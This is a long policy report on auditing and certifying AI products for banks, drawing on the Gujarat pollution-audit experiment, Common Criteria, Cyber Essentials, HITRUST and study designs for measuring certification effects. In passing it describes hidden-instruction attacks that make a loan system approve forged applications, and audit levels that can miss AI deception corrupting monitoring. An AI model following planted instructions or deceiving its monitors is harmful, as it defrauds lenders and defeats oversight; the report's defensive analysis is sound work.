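Credit rating agencies are a well-documented example. They certify how likely borrowers are to repay, and often the borrower pays for the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside one agency. Both teams judged the same kind of product, bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that issued ratings had closer ties to the business side and was less accurate than the internal surveillance team. The gap between the teams' judgments also predicted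 which ratings the agency would later lower. Lack of skill can't fully explain the lower accuracy, since the agency employed people who judged the risks better.

Strobl and Xia compared a credit rating agency that borrowers pay with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

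Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples.

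The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
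3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. These back-checks typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system, which let them compare false reporting in the two groups.

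| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 85% | About 56% | 29 points |
| New system | About 67% | About 62% | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had tended to invent readings just below the limit. They reported particle levels in chimney smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories, but the back-checks found levels in that range at only 19%.

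Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors, and the auditors must have known how to measure pollution all along.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from just above zero to about 0.4, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

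The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The regulator rarely took severe action against small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour when a factory had reason to fear a serious penalty.

Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, but call the figures tentative. They tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Over a longer period, auditors and back-checkers might have started to collude.

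### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

A certification scheme could copy the assignment and payment rules almost directly. The loan company would pay its fee to the scheme, and the scheme would pick a qualified laboratory at random. Learning how an AI product works takes time, so a laboratory might stay assigned to each product for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason.

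Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat the checkers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Two honest laboratories can get very different attack success rates because one has better attackers. A scheme should therefore run two separate checks:

- To check honesty, a second team submits the first laboratory's saved documents to the same frozen version of the product. The results should agree, apart from the model's random variation.
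- To check skill, the second team writes its own attacks. If it finds more weaknesses, the scheme has reason to retrain the first laboratory but not to accuse it of lying.

A scheme can also check whether results cluster suspiciously just below the limit. If the limit is 2% and most products have reported results between 1.5% and 2%, some laboratories may be adjusting their results, or companies may have stopped improving their products once they passed. The scheme can use the honesty check to distinguish between these explanations.

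Assigning auditors at random will probably work less well for the largest AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while few companies build the most advanced models and few auditors can assess them. An auditor who audits the same developer every other year still has a reason to please it.

The effect on pollution may not carry over at all, because a private scheme can't close a factory or cut off its electricity. An honest failing report would improve the loan system only if banks refused to buy the system or a regulator acted on the result.

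### The allegations against Delve

Banks commonly ask their suppliers for software security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for these audits, of faking compliance. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

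Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly false evidence consisted of standard templates. The accusations come from an anonymous blog post, not from a court or regulator.

IANS Research notes that if the accusations against Delve are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls. A bank can protect itself against fraudulent reports by contacting the auditor directly, looking up the auditor's accreditation, and asking which evidence the auditor collected without the help of the company or its software supplier. A report is suspect if it describes the loan system in phrases that would fit any product.

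### Assurance levels for the most advanced AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). With these levels, a reader could tell a three-week test from a year of inspections. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access and duration | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
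|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions and some internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to models, records and staff, with monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
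| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The first pilots at level 1 have taken place, including one in which METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic.

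The most useful part of the proposal is the statement, for each level, of what the audit cannot detect. Existing certificates would be easier to interpret if they included one. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, so they stand to gain if more companies need audits. The proposal is also still a design, and nobody has yet shown that a level 2 audit finds more faults than a level 1 audit.

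Miles Brundage, the lead contributor and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also founded an institute to promote such audits. Fortune's article on the launch, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), mistakenly suggests that the EU's AI Act requires outside assessment of systems that underwrite loans.

### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, also requires developers to publish a safety framework, issue reports on new models and report serious incidents, as do the laws of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of those states requires an independent audit.

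The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The loan company would not be covered, though the supplier of its language model might be.

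The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe important deviations, assess internal controls and explain the methods. The lead auditor signs the report, and within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The law deals with only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The audit provisions don't include random assignment or back-checks. Fines can reach $3 million, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. That is 0.6% of revenue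 for the smallest company the law covers, a much weaker threat than losing electricity.

The audit also checks whether the developer complies with the Act and with its own framework, not how well a model resists attack. The Act requires developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework was too vague to violate.

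Even so, the published reports should give outsiders something new to compare. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns. If employees report a problem the auditor missed, the state will have some evidence about the audit's quality.

### Britain's assurance roadmap

Britain has treated AI auditing mainly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025 under the Starmer government, which has since left office. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and puts the market's contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects that this contribution will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption.

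Independent third parties are a relatively small part of this market, and the department wants to help them grow and improve the quality of their work. Those aims can conflict. In Gujarat, competition between many audit firms pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. A buyer should judge the British plans by whether they make auditors more accurate, rather than by the size of the market.

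### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. If the loan company had revenue of €5 million a year, even the cheapest frontier audit would cost more than 5% of that. A narrower audit of one product should cost much less, and 30 banks that use the same system could share one audit instead of each commissioning its own. For the companies that Illinois covers, a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue.

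Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or expose weaknesses to attackers. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and bar them from copying documents or taking notes. Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in company takeovers, where a separate team examines confidential records. Software that lets evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in public use.

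If these protections stop an auditor from keeping a copy of the logs, a second auditor can't easily check the work. The developer could solve this by storing the evidence on its own premises, in a form it can't alter, until the back-check is over.

A shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add expertise and independence but cannot replace a company's internal safety work. That is true, since an auditor who visits for a month will never know a system as well as the people who built it. But those people also have the most reason to believe in the system, and nobody outside can check their judgment without some independent access.

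Many people with the skills to audit AI companies have worked for them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. This makes more experts available. If a specialist with shares in the company ran the only test for hidden instructions, the bank should ask for someone else to repeat it.

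## What older security certification schemes show about results

AI certification schemes are too new to show whether certified systems suffer fewer successful attacks. Schemes for ordinary software, company networks and websites are much older, and researchers have studied the results of several. Most of these studies can't show whether certification made organisations safer or whether safer organisations applied for certificates. A bank can still use the studies to decide which features to look for in an AI scheme and how far to trust a certifier's success figures.

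### What Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify

Common Criteria is an international scheme that has certified security products such as smartcards and network equipment since about 2000. The vendor lists its security claims in a document called the Security Target, often using a template for that type of product. An accredited laboratory then checks a specific version and configuration of the product against those claims. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how demanding the checks were. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

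FIPS 140, a US standard, covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Masaryk University researcher Mariia Bakhtina points out that a FIPS 140 certificate provides no information about the application around the module. If the loan system encrypts payslips with a certified module, the bank can't tell from the certificate who can read them after decryption.

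### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), from Masaryk University, is the largest study of what happens to certified products. It covers 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were still active. The researchers' program compared each product's maker, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws, and linked 362 products to 3,114 vulnerabilities. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

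The 362 products are about 7% of the total, but the true share is probably much higher. The program found a matching product record for only 684 certificates, and some flaws never enter the database. Smartcard makers rarely use the database, so the researchers left smartcards out of the main analysis.

Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification date. A laboratory can catch only the weaknesses its staff know about or discover, and researchers keep finding new ones. A bank that receives a three-year-old certificate therefore has to look up which vulnerabilities have been found since.

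The 59% depends on how long products were on sale before and after evaluation, as well as on the quality of the evaluation, so it does not by itself show that certification failed. Suppose researchers find ten flaws a year in a product, whether or not it is certified. If the vendor obtains a certificate two years after release and sells the product for another three years, 30 of the 50 flaws, or 60%, will become public after certification. If certification halved the rate, the share would still be 43%. To judge whether certification helps, researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which the study did not include. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had excluded from the evaluation.

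The other 41% of flaws, which were public before certification, may be a better place to look for failures. Vendors had probably fixed many of them by then, but they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check. One vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the evaluation ended.

Early expiry is not a reliable sign of a vulnerability either. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they had been withdrawn. Only two of the products they covered had a matched vulnerability.

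### More demanding evaluations and less severe flaws

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between a product's EAL and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws. Six of the nine individual requirements they examined had similar correlations, between −0.24 and −0.35. The six included independent testing, test coverage, vulnerability assessment and control over versions and configurations.

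The number of vulnerabilities hardly varied with the requirements, and every correlation was weaker than 0.1. A correlation of −0.35 with severity accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, though the researchers call the relationship strong. Vendors also choose different levels for different kinds of product. If simple devices tend to get higher levels than large operating systems, the devices' simplicity could explain the result.

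### Assumptions and shared components

A certificate can also depend on a convenient assumption. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose evaluators assumed that attackers could not connect anything to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection. The effect would be the same if the loan company falsely stated that bank staff supply all the documents.

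Flaws can also spread through certified components. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated secret keys. An Austrian company had sent a warning to EU governments in June, but the warning named other products, and Estonia did not realise that its national identity cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. The Masaryk tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to the products they covered.

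AI products have the same problem because many of them use the same few language models. If somebody finds a new attack on the model inside the loan system, certifiers need a list of every other certified product that uses that model.

The evidence on FIPS 140 consists of individual cases. In one, attackers could recover a chip's secret signing key by measuring how long the chip took to sign messages, even though it was certified under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. Such a case shows that two evaluations can both miss a serious flaw, but not how often they do.

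### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, websites displayed privacy seals from organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine to reassure visitors about how the sites handled personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with about half a million other popular sites, a large comparison group that the Masaryk study lacked. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs signed up for mailing lists, installed downloads and recorded which sites sent junk mail or spread unwanted software.

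| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

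Edelman attributes this to weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and had withdrawn two certificates in ten years. It also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. BBBOnLine accepted only businesses that belonged to a local Better Business Bureau, part of an American network that handles consumer complaints, and had a satisfactory record with those complaints.

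The evidence that BBBOnLine's stricter approach worked is weak. If its certified sites had been average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds for sites with forms or downloads, but the table's estimate for those sites is negative, though not statistically significant. The scheme was also slow and later closed to new applicants.

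TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that it had required every certified site to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if Edelman's figures were correct, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe mostly certified privacy policies. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

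### How selection distorts a comparison

Untrustworthy sites may have had more reason to buy a seal, so Edelman's result doesn't show that the seal made websites worse. In other schemes, careful organisations may be the most eager to apply because they already meet most of the requirements.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, half of them careful and half careless. Each year attackers break into 2% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones, and 200 companies obtain a certificate. In the table, "mostly careful" means that 160 of those 200 are careful, and "mostly careless" means that 160 are careless.

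| Who gets certified | True effect of certification | Break-ins, certified | Break-ins, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful companies | None | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Mostly careless companies | None | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Mostly careful companies | Halves the risk | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Mostly careless companies | Halves the risk | 4.2% | 5.4% |

Certification has no effect in the first two rows, yet it appears to prevent 45% of break-ins in the first and to cause break-ins in the second. When certification halves the risk, the apparent reduction is either 73% or 22%, depending on who applied. An outsider who sees only the last two columns can't tell how much of the difference is due to certification.

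Timing can cause a similar error. Companies often improve their security after an attack, so a study that doesn't record which came first may find that well-protected companies have suffered more attacks. Researchers can deal with both problems by designing the study before the scheme starts, but most studies of older schemes began years afterwards.

### The official evaluation of Cyber Essentials

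The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. Both certificates last one year.

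Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not measure successful attacks, because these are rare in any one organisation and victims may conceal them. It therefore relies mainly on opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

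The comparison with uncertified organisations adds little to this. Certifiers emailed the survey to their own customers, while interviewers telephoned most of the uncertified organisations, only 6% of which took part. Pye Tait could not match the two groups in detail. Uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security as certified ones. Pye Tait suspects the uncertified organisations were overconfident, but if so, confidence may be a poor guide to certified organisations' security too.

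Cyber Essentials users rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. These ratings suggest that careful organisations were more likely to apply and, if accurate, mean that certification changed little. However, the users may have overstated what they would have done, and one large company told interviewers that it had discovered 500 to 600 outdated machines only because of the scheme.

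The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, in which the controls mitigated 99%. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully mitigated 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. These studies estimate what the controls would stop if a company applied them properly, but they don't show whether certified companies do so or how many attacks those companies avoid.

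### Insurance claims and a supplier requirement

Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. Pye Tait cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. By late 2024 the figure was 92%. In a speech titled *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK minister for cyber security said the government could now "prove" the scheme's value.

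The data support the scheme but don't prove that it caused the difference. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, which runs the scheme, the bundled insurance is available to organisations that certify in full, have an annual turnover below £20 million and opt in. Uncertified customers must have obtained the same policy another way, perhaps because they felt more at risk. An analyst would need to compare organisations of similar size, in the same industry and with a similar history of attacks. The number of claims can also differ from the number of attacks, because an organisation that received its policy as an extra may forget to claim on it.

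Selection would have to be very strong to explain all of a 92% difference. In the invented example, careful companies made up 80% of the certified group, yet a certificate with no effect appeared to prevent only 45% of break-ins. The controls therefore seem likely to have prevented some claims, though the true reduction could be much smaller than 92%.

Another case avoids part of the selection problem. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* identifies the company as St James's Place, which made the certificate mandatory and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Since careless partners had to take part too, the drop can't be due only to careful ones volunteering. But the company may have introduced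 other protections at the same time, or imposed the requirement after an unusually bad year. A comparison with similar businesses that had no such requirement would have shown how much incidents fell anyway.

National attack figures can't show whether certification works. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that attacks in Britain were at record levels in 2024, but fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. Even if certification had stopped every attack on certified organisations, the national total would hardly have changed.

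### ISO/IEC 27001 and the payment-card standard

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is the older equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, surveyed German organisations and compared those that held a certificate with those that applied the standard without one. Both groups used the standard, so a difference between them might show the value of the outside audit. According to Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, the certified organisations reported fewer security breaches.

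Certified organisations may still have had better security to begin with, or been less willing to admit breaches. Mirtsch also points out that organisations often certify only one part of their business, such as a data centre. If attackers steal records from another department, the breach counts as one at a certified organisation, even though the auditor never examined that department.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee basic protection. In the Pye Tait survey, 53 organisations held one but had never obtained Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five controls Cyber Essentials requires.

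Other researchers have used share prices to judge certification, with mixed results. Özmen and colleagues cite studies of 32 American companies and of 25 European and American ones that found no significant benefit from ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and a study of 111 announcements that found a positive reaction. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined 145 Cyber Essentials certificates awarded between 2014 and 2018 and found that share prices rose significantly. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a certificate, which can be wrong. Edelman cites research in which online shops with seals charged higher prices without losing customers, so even a seal that reveals little about safety might be profitable.

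PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card data, complicates attempts to measure the effect of other schemes. In the Pye Tait survey, 13% of Cyber Essentials users also used PCI DSS, compared with 2% of organisations that had never been certified. If Cyber Essentials users suffered fewer thefts, PCI DSS might be part of the reason.

Investigations after thefts can also mislead researchers about whether compliance prevents theft, unless they inspect shops that avoided theft as well. Suppose inspectors find that 45 of 50 shops that lost card data were breaking the payment-card standard. If equally careful inspectors found that 45 of 50 shops that had avoided theft were breaking it too, compliance would have made no visible difference.

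### HITRUST's own success figures

Few certifiers publish breach rates every year, but the American certifier HITRUST does. Its *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) describes HITRUST's programme as the only one of its kind with "statistically proven outcomes". HITRUST calculates its breach rates for certified environments, which may be only part of an organisation.

| Period | Certified environments that reported a breach |
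|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 together | 0.64% |
| 2024 | 0.59% |
| 2025 | 0.38% |

HITRUST presents the change from 99.36% to 99.41% breach-free as an improvement, but the two figures cover different periods. HITRUST originally reported the first as a 0.64% breach rate over two years, while the 0.59% rate in HITRUST (2025) covers 2024 alone. If the earlier breaches were spread evenly, the rate was about 0.32% a year. On that basis, the breach rate nearly doubled in 2024, then fell in 2025 but stayed above its earlier level.

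A reader also needs the number of environments to judge whether such changes are meaningful. With 1,000 environments, the difference between 2024 and 2025 would be about two breaches, which could easily be due to chance.

HITRUST (2026) contrasts its 2025 result with surveys in which more than 40% of organisations had experienced a breach. The figures aren't directly comparable, because HITRUST counts breaches by certified environment and the surveys count them by organisation. If attackers break into one of a hospital group's 20 certified environments, the breach rate is 5% by environment but 100% by organisation. Organisations in a survey may also report breaches from several years, and may have more reason to be frank than customers reporting to the company that certifies them.

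HITRUST (2026) also claims in an infographic that none of the 50 most significant healthcare breaches occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common certification is. If 2% of the environments where such breaches could happen were certified and certification had no effect, there would still be about a 36% chance that all 50 occurred in uncertified ones. PECB, which has a commercial interest in ISO 27001 certification, makes a similar argument in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*.

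HITRUST's figures have some value because they show that the certifier collects breach reports, and a high rate would have clearly warned buyers. If HITRUST kept its counting method constant and published the number of environments, outsiders could also follow the trend. But the figures can't show how many breaches certification prevented, because nobody knows how many the same customers would have suffered without it.

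Older schemes show even less about AI security. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* uses the 99.62% breach-free rate for 2025 to promote its AI security certificate, but that rate covers HITRUST-certified environments in general. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announces that customers can now buy the AI certificate separately and says the certificate's requirements cover over 97% of known attack techniques. HITRUST calculated this figure by comparing the requirements with reports of attacks. A requirement to filter inputs may therefore count as covering attacks that hide instructions in the input, even if most of those attacks get through the filter. A bank could learn more by asking HITRUST how many AI systems it has certified, what incidents those systems have had, and what happened when they were attacked.

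### Features that went with better results

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single feature, so the features listed below are reasonable guesses about what works. Some should work better for AI than others.

1. Control over versions and configurations. In the Masaryk study, this had one of the strongest links with less severe flaws. It is likely to matter at least as much for AI, where models and prompts change often. It also works without a full understanding of attacks, since an assessor only has to establish which version is running.

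2. Independent checks. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe and certified a smaller share of bad sites, though its advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence that independence makes auditors more honest. Honesty should matter just as much in AI schemes, but an honest assessor can still miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

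3. Thorough testing. Common Criteria products that met stricter requirements for test coverage and vulnerability assessment tended to have less severe flaws. This will probably carry over only in part. Testers can check every documented function of a firewall, but they can't try every possible hidden instruction.

4. A short list of basic controls. Cyber Essentials works best against common attacks on ordinary computers, and it should protect the servers that run the loan system in the same way. Hidden instructions are harder, because no software update reliably stops a language model from following them. The closest equivalents are limits on what the model may do, such as denying it access to the payment system.

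5. Frequent renewal. Cyber Essentials certificates last one year, and the scheme's owners review the controls on a 12-month cycle. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the lower number of claims. As with yearly audits, the interval is probably too long for AI products, which change faster.

6. A requirement that covers everyone. St James's Place reported fewer incidents after it required certificates from all its partners, including those that might never have volunteered. A bank could do the same with its AI suppliers, and the speed of technical change is no obstacle to this. The benefit would still depend on the certificate, because a universal requirement for a weak test mainly produces more paperwork.

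## Designing a study of whether a new scheme works

Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 but did not commission an evaluation of its impact until July 2023, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's summary of the Pye Tait survey. The UK government's earlier *Cyber Essentials Process Evaluation* has an appendix on whether such a study was feasible. By 2023 it was too late to measure how secure the first certificate holders had been before they applied. The owner of a new AI scheme can avoid this problem by planning the study before issuing any certificates.

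### From requirement to harm

A certification scheme reduces harm in several steps. A requirement changes what companies do, the new practice makes products harder to attack, fewer attacks succeed, and people lose less. The table gives an indicator for each step, using a hypothetical scheme for loan systems. The times are rough estimates, counted from the day the scheme opens.

| Link | Indicator | Earliest useful measurement |
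|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Share of requirements that two assessors, working separately, interpret the same way | Before opening |
| Changed practice | Share of releases that companies test for hidden instructions before shipping | 3–6 months, from release logs |
| Better test results | Share of products that fail an independent attack test | 6–12 months, if researchers also tested them before certification |
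| Fewer incidents | Share of banks each year that approve a loan because of a hidden instruction | 1 year, but usually several |
| Less harm | Losses from all forged applications, and number of people whose data leaked | 2 years or more, because fraudulent loans take time to default |

Measuring every link helps the owner find out why a scheme isn't working. If companies run more tests but their products fail just as often, the required tests are probably too weak. If products resist attacks better but banks have as many incidents as before, attackers may have found a method that the tests don't cover. The last indicator includes all forged applications because fraudsters who give up on hidden instructions may go back to forging payslips.

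Fraudsters may also move to uncertified banks. Suppose they succeed 100 times a year, 50 of them at certified banks, and certification shifts 20 of those 50 cases to uncertified banks. Certified banks then have 30 cases and uncertified banks have 70, so certified banks appear 57% safer although the total hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need to track total losses as well as the difference between the two groups.

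### Seven study designs

To measure a scheme's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The first four designs in the table use differences that already exist between organisations or periods. The other three require the scheme's operators or the researchers to intervene.

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same measurement before and after certification | Attacks, models or reporting habits change at the same time |
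| Matched comparison | Certified and uncertified organisations of similar size, industry and attack history | The groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as how careful the managers are |
| Staggered introduction | Groups that join at different times for reasons unrelated to their risk | The keenest join first, or the others prepare early |
| Comparison around a legal size threshold | A rule with a cut-off and many companies close to it | Companies stay below the cut-off on purpose |
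| Random assignment of assessors | A scheme that decides who assesses whom | It shows the effect of better assessment, not of certification as a whole |
| Blind re-testing | Access to certified and uncertified products, and testers who don't know which is which | Certified products may have been better from the start |
| Planted flaws | Products with known faults, and secrecy | The flaws are unlike real ones, or assessors recognise the test |

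A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design, but it works poorly for AI. Attackers improve so quickly that certified products could fail more often than a year earlier and still be much safer than they would have been without the scheme. Results vary even for conventional cybersecurity rules. *What Work?* used breach reports to judge several new regulations. Three showed no effect, while New York's rule for financial companies was followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. Differences in the rules' scope, content and penalties may explain the mixed results, so the New York result may not apply elsewhere.

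Matching works best when the treatment was assigned at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. Companies usually volunteer for certification, so careful ones may apply more often. Comparing certificate holders with companies that have applied and are still waiting partly corrects for this, since both groups wanted a certificate.

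### Staggered laws and a size threshold

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty US states passed laws that make organisations tell people when their data has leaked. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used the differences in when states adopted each provision to estimate its effect. The method, synthetic control, compares a state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not yet done so. Researchers choose the weights so that the average rate of identity-theft reports is close to the state's rate in the period before it adopted the provision.

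Requiring companies to notify state regulators of data breaches reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%, while the basic duty to inform the public reduced them by 3–5%. Reports rose by about 5% in states that required disclosure even of breaches with a low risk of harm. The operators of an AI scheme should therefore record which edition of its requirements each company had to meet, because an average over all editions could hide the effect of one that works.

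*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether they work "far from settled". Two decades of data from fifty states haven't ended the debate, so incident reports from the first few years of a single AI scheme are unlikely to show clearly whether it works.

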